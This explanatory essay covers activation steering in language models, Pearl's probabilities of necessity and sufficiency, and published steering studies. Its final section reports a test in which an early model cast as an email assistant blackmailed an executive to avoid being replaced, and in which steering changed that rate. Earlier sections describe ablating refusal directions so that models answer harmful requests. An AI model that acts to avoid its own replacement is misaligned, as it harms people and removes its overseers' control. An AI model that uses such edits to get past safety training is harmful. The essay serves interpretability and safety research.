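# Steering language models by adding or subtracting feature directions: what it shows about the causes of behaviour

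## What does it mean to steer a model by adding or subtracting a direction?

Activation steering changes what a language model does while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A researcher adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the numbers the model computes partway through, then compares the resulting text with what the model writes without the change. Many researchers want to use steering to control models, for instance to make them less toxic or less ready to flatter. Others use it to test what causes a behaviour. They often call a direction sufficient for a behaviour if adding it makes the behaviour appear, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour vanish. Judging such claims requires knowing something about what the arithmetic does inside the model.

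### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it receives, so every token has one running vector that all the layers read from and add to. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its contents at one layer for one token an activation. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token,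 picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Steering is based on the idea that a feature, a property the model represents internally, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Early support came from the 2013 word2vec system, in which adding and subtracting word vectors could complete analogies. Researchers have since found directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment in full language models, as Braun recounts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025).

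The linear representation hypothesis generalises this idea. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes two of its tenets from Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic: a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors together, and it represents a more intense feature by a longer vector in the same direction. Hewitt disputes both. In Hewitt's experiments, one fitted direction steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two fitted vectors add up to one that steers towards a task unrelated to either. Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear, which leaves the hypothesis as an approximation that needs checking case by case. The steering operation does not depend on the hypothesis, because one can add any vector to an activation, whatever the vector stands for.

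### The steering equation

Let h be the activation at a chosen layer and token, v the steering vector, and α (alpha) the coefficient. Steering replaces h with

h' = h + αv

and lets the model carry on. Every later layer then computes from the altered activation, and attention spreads the change to later tokens. The addition is simple, but what the rest of the model makes of it may not be.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) steered the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of merit. They asked the model about a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal. When they added the vector with a coefficient of 2, the model called this a great idea. With a coefficient of −2, which subtracts the vector, it declined to recommend the diet and explained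 why desserts are unhealthy.

The equation leaves three choices open, and each can decide whether the test works.

The layer matters because a model builds up its representations gradually. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. When they plotted the activations used to make their vectors, examples of a behaviour began to separate from examples of its opposite about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, this happened abruptly at layer 10. A vector taken from an earlier layer would have contained little of the behaviour. Steering towards simpler properties can work best at earlier layers. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings. This already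 worked at the first layer and was most effective at layer 6, where over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering.

The choice of token positions determines how often the vector is added. Turner and colleagues added theirs near the start of the prompt and relied on attention to carry the effect to later tokens. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt. A researcher can also take the vector from one position and add it at another, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes the equation with separate symbols for the two. In its main test, both are the position just before the model's answer.

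The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. The distance moved is the size of α times the length of v, so a coefficient of 2 on a long vector can disturb the model more than a coefficient of 10 on a short one. Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of coefficients they used because human readers and a GPT-4 grader both found that larger ones lowered the quality of the text.

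### Subtracting is not removing

Real activations have a thousand or more dimensions, but a three-dimensional example can show how steering differs from two operations that are easily confused with it. Take an activation h = (2, 1, 0) and a direction v = (0, 1, 0), which has length 1. The component of h along v is 1, the middle number of h. For any v of length 1, this component is the dot product h·v, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding the results.

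Adding 3v gives (2, 4, 0), and subtracting 3v gives (2, −2, 0). Ablation removes the activation's component along v, leaving (2, 0, 0). Clamping sets that component to a value the researcher chose in advance, so clamping to 5 gives (2, 5, 0). The differences are clearer with another token whose activation already has a larger component along v, such as (2, 4, 0).

| Operation | Formula | Starting from (2, 1, 0) | Starting from (2, 4, 0) |
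|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3v | h + 3v | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 7, 0) |
| Subtract 3v | h − 3v | (2, −2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Ablate | h − (h·v)v | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Clamp to 5 | h − (h·v)v + 5v | (2, 5, 0) | (2, 5, 0) |

Subtracting 3v overshoots on one token, driving the component below zero, and falls short on the other, where some of it remains. It removes the component only if the component is exactly 3. So if a model stops refusing when a researcher subtracts a refusal vector, the result does not show that the model needed the refusal direction to refuse. The subtraction may have moved the activation into a region that represents something else, such as eager compliance. Ablation tests more directly whether the model needs the direction.

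Adding or subtracting the direction leaves the gap between the two tokens at 3, while ablation and clamping remove it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes it as a major limitation that adding a fixed vector ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient alone may not determine how the steered model behaves. Clamping fixes the final value but discards what the model had computed along the direction. Ablation sets the component to zero, which need not mean that the property is absent. If ordinary text without the property averages 2 along v, ablation pushes the component below its normal level.

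### Where the directions come from

Researchers most often find a direction by recording a model's activations with and without a property and taking the difference. Panickssery and colleagues turned this into a standard method called contrastive activation addition. Later papers also cite their work under the name Rimsky. One of the behaviours they studied was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. The method works roughly as follows.

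1. Collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; answer A consents and answer B refuses.
2. Make two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and one ending in the other letter. The copies differ in a single token.
3. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at the answer letter, at one layer.
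4. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all the questions. The average is the steering vector.
5. Choose a layer and a coefficient, add the vector while the model answers questions that played no part in making it, and compare the answers with those of the unsteered model.

Subtracting within each pair removes whatever the two copies share, such as the subject of the question. Averaging across pairs then removes the difference between the letters A and B, provided each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. Anything else that regularly accompanies the behaviour stays in the vector. Turner and colleagues had used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", which is quicker but leaves more noise. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) covers both cases with one formula, in which the vector is either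 one difference or the mean of many.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The method worked less well for sycophancy on the same kind of test. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it did not raise the probability.

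A direction can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish activations with the property from activations without it. The probe's weights form the direction. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared probe directions with difference-of-means vectors and with directions from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which data vary most. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13 and tuned the coefficient separately for each method. On corrigibility questions, the average probability of the target answer was 86% with the difference of means, 79% with the probe and 64% with the first principal component of the differences. On questions about coordinating with other AIs, the figures were 69%, 42% and 47%, in the same order.

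Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference brings the negative examples closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This is because a mean minimises squared error. The proof covers the distance between activations, but not what the model will do once an activation has moved.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone naming a property beforehand. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers name each dictionary entry afterwards, based on a person's or another model's reading of the texts on which it is most active. To steer with an entry, they can add its direction or clamp its activation to a high value.

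Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can also produce a steering vector directly. The researcher freezes the model, starts from an arbitrary vector and calculates how a small change in each of its numbers would alter the probability of the desired responses. The researcher then adjusts the numbers to raise that probability and repeats the process, usually with a penalty that discourages unwanted changes. Hewitt argues that such vectors steer better than difference-of-means vectors while preserving the quality of the text, and sees no reason to regard the other kinds as more natural. Im and Li's comparison does not conflict with this, because it did not include vectors fitted to the model's output. Success with a fitted vector is different evidence from success with a difference-of-means vector, because the fitting procedure searches for a vector that produces the behaviour.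 A difference-of-means vector is computed from activations recorded while the model processed examples, so its effect on output is a further finding.

### A short history

Most of the best-known demonstrations date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now long out of date. Subramani and colleagues (2022), whom Turner and colleagues name as a forerunner, used gradient descent to find vectors that made a frozen model produce particular sentences, with a separate search for each vector. In 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that simple subtraction could produce a steering vector. When they added the difference between "Love" and "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued a sentence beginning "I hate you because" with praise of the other person's beauty. Within months, Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs instead of one and steered chat models that already had safety training.

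Steering reached a wider public in May 2024, when Anthropic described a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned the feature up, the model's replies began to centre on the bridge, and in one example it described itself as the bridge. They clamped this SAE feature rather than adding a fixed vector. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the setting was extreme, at ten times the feature's maximum activation.

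### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

Current practice has moved far from adding one fixed vector, and steering can be described in other terms, as a case from November 2026 shows. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, the stored numbers that training normally sets. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues described this as native editing of weights. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objected that Astra had not worked from the raw weights alone, because it wrote Python programs and could run the small model on up to 50 batches of practice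 problems.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to activation steering. The edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) sets out the mechanics in detail, starting with the contrastive recipe. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to loop, repeating the same few lines until it runs out of room; 93% of its answers on MATH-500 hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it, and took the difference between the average activations for the productive and looping texts. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the loop direction u.

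Astra then built the push into the weights. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of its last weight matrix, and the current token determines how much of each column goes into the sum. For each column w that it edited, Astra subtracted a multiple k of the column's component along u:

w' = w − k(u·w)u

With k = 1 the column no longer writes anything along u. With k = 6, the value Astra settled on, a column that used to write an amount a along u now writes −5a. The effect on the residual stream is

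h' = h + s·u

where s is −k times whatever the edited columns would have written along u at that token. This is the steering equation with a coefficient that the model's own state sets afresh at each token. When the edited columns write strongly towards looping, the push back is strong, and when they are silent there is no push.

Astra's trials also compare removing a direction with pushing against it. On practice problems the unedited model scored about 9%. Setting k = 1 for every column in two layers, which stops those columns from writing along u, raised the score to 33%, and k = 3 raised it to 48%. Editing only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u, with k = 6, gave 55%. Using a random direction gave 12.5%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the gain. Setting k = 1 does not fully ablate u from the residual stream, because what other parts of the model have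 written along u remains.

The improvement came from ending loops, so u should not be called a direction for mathematical skill. After the edit, the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%, and scores on a test of instruction following also roughly tripled. Astra could not meaningfully improve performance in mathematics on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops.

It is less clear how much the varying strength contributes. Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training a second vector that determines how hard to push along the same direction, which suggests that it helps to vary the strength with the current activation. But Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, got much of the benefit from a constant push. Syed used gradients to retrain a tiny share of the same model's weights and found that one form of the resulting edit acts as a constant vector in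 the residual stream. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched that edit's accuracy. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Syed's strongest gradient edits scored about 46% on MATH-500 and Astra's edit scored 52%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's reached 62% at the longer limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's alone.

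## What does it mean for a feature to be sufficient for a behaviour?

In logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q holds in every case where P does. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited...*, Grace Lindsay gives the example that knowing a man is a bachelor is enough to know that he is unmarried. A steering vector is not sufficient in this sense, because it does nothing without a trained model to turn the altered activation into text.

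Researchers who steer models use "sufficient" in a weaker sense, calling a feature sufficient for a behaviour if adding the feature would have produced the behaviour in cases where it was absent. A feature is necessary if removing it would have made the behaviour disappear in cases where the behaviour was present. Both are counterfactual claims, which describe what would have happened if one thing had been different.

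### Pearl's two probabilities

In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed both ideas as probabilities, mainly for use in epidemiology and law. Let x mean that the cause is present and x′ that it is absent, and let y mean that the effect occurs and y′ that it does not. A subscript marks an intervention, so y_x means that the effect would occur if someone made the cause present. The vertical bar means "given that".

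PS = P(y_x | x′, y′)

PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in a case where both the cause and the effect were absent, the effect would have occurred if the cause had been present. For a disease, it is the chance that a healthy person who was never exposed would have fallen ill if exposed. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to cases where both were present. In the disease example, it is the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure.

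A cause can have a high probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), or the reverse. Pearl gives the example of oxygen in a room that catches fire. PN is high because the fire would not have happened without oxygen, but PS is low because almost every room contains oxygen and it hardly ever starts a fire. Pearl interprets PS as reflecting whether there is a process that can produce the effect, and PN as reflecting whether anything else could have sustained it.

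In steering, suppose the cause is a feature being strongly present in the activations and the effect is the model refusing a request. A researcher can estimate the probability of sufficiency (PS) by adding the feature's direction on prompts the model did not refuse, and the probability of necessity (PN) by ablating the direction on prompts it did refuse. Strictly, Pearl's definitions also require the feature to be absent from the original activations on the PS prompts and present on the PN prompts, so the researcher has to check the activations as well as the answers when choosing prompts.

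### A worked example with refusal

Suppose a researcher adds a refusal direction on 100 prompts that the model had not refused, and the model now refuses 90 of them. The researcher then ablates the same direction on 100 prompts that the model had refused, and it still refuses 70.

The estimate of PS is 90/100, or 0.9. The estimate of PN is 30/100, or 0.3, because only 30 refusals disappeared. The feature can clearly produce refusal, but in 70% of the refusals something else was enough to keep the model refusing.

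The model may still have been using the feature on those 70 prompts and switched to another route once it was removed, much as a building with a backup generator keeps its lights on through a power cut. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system, as sufficient for retrieving a memory, even though several studies had found that it isn't necessary for retrieval. The review recommends calling such an area dispensable under a defined set of conditions, rather than unimportant.

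Pearl also defines a combined measure, PNS, the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. It follows from the other two:

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS

If the 200 prompts are the whole population, and the feature was present on exactly the prompts that the model refused, PNS is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. If the model had refused 90% of the prompts instead, the same PN and PS would give a PNS of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. PNS therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts, which is a good reason to report PN and PS separately.

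Averages can be even less informative. Suppose a researcher reports only that a push raised the refusal rate on 100 mixed prompts from 40% to 60%. At least 20 of the 60 prompts that the model used to answer must have switched to refusal, but all 60 might have, if the push also stopped all 40 original refusals. PS could therefore be anything from one third to 1.

Tian and Pearl (2000) derive bounds of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* and prove that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity (epidemiologists call it "no prevention"), which means that the cause never prevents an effect that would otherwise have occurred. Under monotonicity, PS in this example is exactly one third. There is little reason to assume this of steering, since the same vector can push the answers to some prompts in the wrong direction.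 A researcher who has kept the answer to each prompt, with and without steering, can instead count how many answers switched.

### Why subtraction fits neither test

The probability of necessity (PN) is defined by comparing the presence of a cause with its absence, but subtracting a feature direction can push a model's activations past the point where the feature is absent. A behaviour that stops after subtraction may therefore not have been caused by the feature. Similarly, air conditioning can cool a room that was heated by the sun rather than the radiator.

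Suppose the researcher in the refusal example also subtracts the direction on the 100 prompts that the model refused, and this stops 90 of the refusals. Ablation stopped only 30, so on at least 60 prompts the model still refused after ablation removed the direction, but not after subtraction. Counting these 60 as evidence of necessity would triple the estimate of PN.

Subtracting v is the same as adding −v, so the experiment is better described as a sufficiency test for −v. It shows that adding −v can make the model answer where it would have refused. Confirming this requires reading the outputs, because a model can also stop refusing by writing nonsense.

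Ablation can have a milder version of the same problem, because zero may be lower than the component's normal value on harmless text. Replacing the component with its average on harmless text comes closer to the comparison PN requires.

### Sufficient under which conditions?

A PS of 0.9 is specific to the model, layer, token positions, coefficient and prompts used in the experiment, as well as the method of choosing output tokens and the criterion for counting a response as a refusal. Changing any of these can change the PS even if the direction stays the same. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, for instance, worked far better at some layers of GPT-2-XL than at others.

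Neuroscientists have argued for years over what "sufficient" means, because they also switch parts of a system on and off to find out what causes behaviour. Many use optogenetics, which controls selected neurons with light. If activating a group of neurons produces a behaviour and silencing the group stops it, they often call the group "necessary and sufficient" for the behaviour.

In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2017), Gomez-Marin objected that calling a circuit sufficient for a behaviour presents what the scientist needs to do as what the animal needs. If activating a circuit makes a cat chase a mouse, the activation was enough for the experimenter to see a chase, but that doesn't explain how the cat normally comes to chase mice. Gomez-Marin concludes that "to intervene is not to explain", and calls such a circuit only "relatively sufficient" because its effect depends on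 everything else in the animal and the experiment.

In *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* (2018), Yoshihara and Yoshihara argue that the phrase misuses logic. In a definition, the same condition is both necessary and sufficient. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square. In biology, different experiments test necessity and sufficiency, so the conditions they identify need not match. Yoshihara and Yoshihara note in particular that "sufficient" can be read in several ways in optogenetics. They suggest "indispensable and inducing" instead, but would rather researchers explain the limits of each experiment than rely on any short phrase. Their paper prompted an editorial in Nature, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018).

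Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists had used the words for some 70 years as shorthand for experimental results. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling it prevents the process, and sufficient if extra activity of the gene causes the process where or when it would not normally occur. They point out that no biologist takes this to mean that a piece of DNA in a test tube of water would be enough. They see "inducing" as replacing one shorthand with another. The newer word has had some use, for example in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of auditory cortex research that puts "inducing" beside "sufficiency".

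The two sides disagree more about vocabulary than about evidence. Anderson and Sternberg also favour adding qualifications where there is room. They accept that the full phrase is more ambiguous for groups of neurons than for single genes, since activating a group might produce a behaviour through some of its neurons, while silencing the group might stop the behaviour through others.

This ambiguity carries over to steering vectors. For example, a refusal vector computed as a difference of means might mix a representation of harm with one of apologetic wording. Adding the vector might cause refusals through the apologetic component, while ablating it might prevent them by removing the harm component. The vector would then pass both tests, even though neither component would pass both.

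Anderson and Sternberg also distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones. Petrol is a permissive cause of a car's motion, because the car needs it to move but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either stops the car. In a language model, a direction needed for writing any fluent sentence would be permissive for refusal. Ablating it would end refusals along with all other fluent writing, and only an experiment that adds the direction could distinguish it from a direction that drives refusal in particular.

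Plain wording avoids most of these problems, as in "Adding this vector at layer 14 with a coefficient of 2 made the model refuse 90 of 100 harmless requests." Once the conditions are stated, "sufficient" is convenient shorthand for such a result.

### Three levels of causal claim

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on the internals of language models, with refusal as its main example. Its counterfactual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse.

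| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations at this layer change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's mechanism for refusal, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
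| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused refusal on this run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

Pearl distinguishes association from intervention, or seeing from doing. In one of his examples, someone who sees a garden sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season. Likewise, the activation along a direction may differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers because both the activation and the refusal depend on something earlier in the network. The activation would then predict refusal even if changing it had no effect on whether the model refuses.

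Steering provides evidence at the level of intervention. Joshi and colleagues conclude that if refusal rises and falls with the coefficient, the researcher has found a "control handle", but not necessarily that the model has an internal variable for refusal and that v is that variable. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and steering may change refusal through a shortcut that the model's normal computation does not use.

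Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the method could support. They treat these as possible mismatches rather than errors, because verbs such as "encodes" may be customary in the field. The count still shows how easily a reader could mistake a result about controlling a model for a finding about how it works.

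### Can anyone check a counterfactual claim about a model?

Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is true of people. A patient who took an aspirin cannot also have not taken it, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same headache. Pearl's recipe for such cases has three steps:

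1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background factors behind this particular case.
2. Action: change the cause.
3. Prediction: work out the result with the background factors held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues argue that standard interventions on activations perform only the action step, because researchers lack the causal model that abduction and prediction require.

This seems too pessimistic about the effect of an edit. The background factors in a run of a language model are its weights, the prompt and any random numbers used to choose tokens, and a researcher can hold all of these fixed. The network's code specifies how each layer affects the next, so researchers don't have to guess how the change spreads. If the software always picks the most probable token, it uses no random numbers, and a second run with the edit shows what the model would have written on that occasion. This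 answers the counterfactual question in Joshi and colleagues' jailbreak example. If the model refuses when rerun with the edit, the edit would have caused refusal on the original run.

Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so a different answer on the second run might come from the edit or from different random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) deals with this by separating the scores the model gives each candidate token, called logits, from the randomness in choosing one. It uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number from a particular distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

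A model might choose between two first words, "Sure" with a logit of 2.0 and "Sorry" with a logit of 1.0, by adding a random number to each logit and picking the word with the higher total. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5, the totals are 2.3 and 1.5, and the model begins with "Sure". If a steering vector changes the logits to 1.2 and 2.4, the same random numbers give totals of 1.5 and 2.9, and the model begins with "Sorry". Only the logits differ between the two runs, so the steering vector alone accounts for the change.

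*Gumbel Machine* (2026) records these random numbers during one run and replays them after a change to the prompt to produce altered versions of student writing. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* infers suitable random numbers from text that a model has already written. Its experiments with this method showed that common ways of editing a model's internals have considerable unwanted side effects.

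Replaying the numbers gives the true counterfactual only if the software really chose its tokens in this way. Another sampling procedure could give every token the same probability and yet respond differently to the edit on a particular run. Pearl points out that frequencies alone cannot determine what would have happened in a single case, because that also depends on the functions that link cause to effect. Researchers can usually look up or choose a language model's sampling procedure.

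Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when the counterfactual concerns a concept. Anyone with access to the model can observe whether it would have refused if the activation had been h + 3v. They can't observe whether it would have refused if it had regarded the request as harmful, because no known operation changes that judgement and nothing else. Adding v changes the judgement only if v carries the model's representation of harm, which is what is in doubt. Rewriting the request to make it harmful doesn't isolate the judgement either, because it also changes the words. Rerunning the model therefore shows the effect of the edit, but interpreting the edit as a change of concept requires further evidence.

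### Three claims that researchers often run together

When a researcher adds a vector v and the behaviour appears, the word "sufficient" can stand for any of three claims:

- Some push along v produces the behaviour.
- An amount of v that occurs naturally produces the behaviour.
- The concept that v is named after produces the behaviour.

Suppose the component along a refusal direction averages 1 on prompts that the model answers and 4 on prompts that it refuses, and never exceeds 6 on ordinary text. If the model starts refusing only when steering raises the component to 20, the experiment supports only the claim that some push along the direction is sufficient for refusal. The model never reaches 20 without steering, so the result is little evidence of why it refuses in normal use.

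If raising the component from 1 to 4 is enough, the result also supports the claim about natural amounts. Supporting this claim requires measuring how large the component is without steering, which many steering tests omit. Even then, the rest of the activation still comes from a harmless prompt, and a refusal-sized component may never occur alongside it on real text. Keeping the component within its unsteered range is therefore necessary for a natural activation but does not guarantee one.

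Many demonstrations have not shown that a feature is sufficient at its normal strength. *Case Study: SAE Features*, a review of the evidence for sparse autoencoder features, notes that researchers usually clamp features at five to ten times their typical activation. The review accepts that clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature reliably produces text about the bridge and counts this as a form of sufficiency, but it describes the feature's contribution at normal strength as unmeasured.

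The claim about the concept needs different evidence, which adding a smaller amount of the feature does not provide. *Case Study: SAE Features* suggests that a feature labelled "deception" might respond to formal language combined with negation. If adding a natural amount of that feature made a model write false statements, that amount would be sufficient for false statements under the tested conditions, whatever the feature represents. A model's representation of deception might also cause its lies even though adding v has no effect, because the researcher's vector missed that representation.

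## What have the best-known steering tests found?

The worked example about refusal used invented numbers, but *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports the results of both tests on real models. Since then, researchers have steered Anthropic's Claude models with vectors for emotions and for awareness of being tested, and measured the effects on blackmail, cheating and sabotage. These behaviours matter more for safety than refusing a harmless request, but the evidence about them is mostly evidence of sufficiency.

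### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless requests. The models refused harmless requests when this direction was added and refused fewer harmful ones when it was ablated.

The additions tested whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal, using requests that the models would normally answer. The ablations, which avoid the overshoot of subtraction, tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal, using requests that the models would normally refuse.

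The claim that refusal depends on a single direction is harder to defend. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports several refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and describes steering with weighted sums of them. It also breaks down steering vectors for sycophancy and finds features for truthfulness inside them, so a vector named after one behaviour can combine several features. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one of these truthfulness features was most active on the correct answer 56.1% of the time, compared with the model's own accuracy of 68.8%.

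Several refusal directions are compatible with the results of Arditi and colleagues if the directions overlap. Suppose a model has two refusal directions, u and w, each of length 1, with a dot product of 0.6. Adding 5u raises the component along w by 5 × 0.6 = 3, so a researcher who adds only u also pushes along w. Ablation spills over in the same way. If the activation is 4w, its component along u is 2.4, and ablating u leaves

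4w − 2.4u

whose component along w is 4 − 2.4 × 0.6 = 2.56. Removing u has taken away 36% of the component along w, which might be enough to stop a refusal. If u and w were perpendicular, ablating u would leave w untouched, and the model could go on refusing.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that different steering methods use interchangeable circuits when researchers apply them at the same layer. A circuit is the set of attention heads, MLPs and connections through which an effect reaches the output. Because different vectors can work through the same circuit, researchers can infer little about how many mechanisms a model has for refusal from the number of directions that cause it. Success with a second steering method is also weaker confirmation than it looks. If a difference-of-means vector and a vector fitted by gradient descent both cause refusal through the same circuit, the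 researcher has found two ways to trigger a single cause.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering can change more than refusals, which are usually recognisable from the first few words of a reply. It can also change a choice that a model may reach only after long reasoning, such as whether to blackmail someone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions. Anthropic takes no position on whether the model feels anything. It uses "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human emotions and depend on internal representations of emotion concepts.

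Anthropic's researchers began with a list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They asked the model to write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They used the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion's stories as the vector for that emotion.

Before steering, the researchers checked when these vectors were active. Across a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Emotional wording alone could explain that, so they also compared prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user says they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activity just before the model's reply increased for the "afraid" vector and decreased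 for the "calm" vector. Since only the number changed, the vectors must have been responding to what the dose implied.

The first steering test concerned the model's preferences. The researchers wrote a list of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings, and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. This correlation was consistent with the effect of steering. When the researchers added the vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read one of the options, its preference for that option increased.

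Steering only one option in the pair is a good design because the other option serves as a comparison. Steering on the whole prompt might make every option more attractive to the model, or change how it chooses between any two things. The result shows that steering with these vectors is sufficient to make an activity more attractive to the model, but not that the vectors are necessary for the model to have preferences.

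In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was used for the test, and it chose blackmail 22% of the time across a suite of similar scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

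The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, so it can reflect other characters' desperation as well as Alex's. It became active again as the model wrote its response, and spiked when the model noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails.

Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate above 22%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced particularly extreme responses, including one in which the model wrote that it had to choose between blackmail and death. Subtracting "nervous" also made blackmail more common, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Steering moderately towards anger increased blackmail too, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed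 its leverage.

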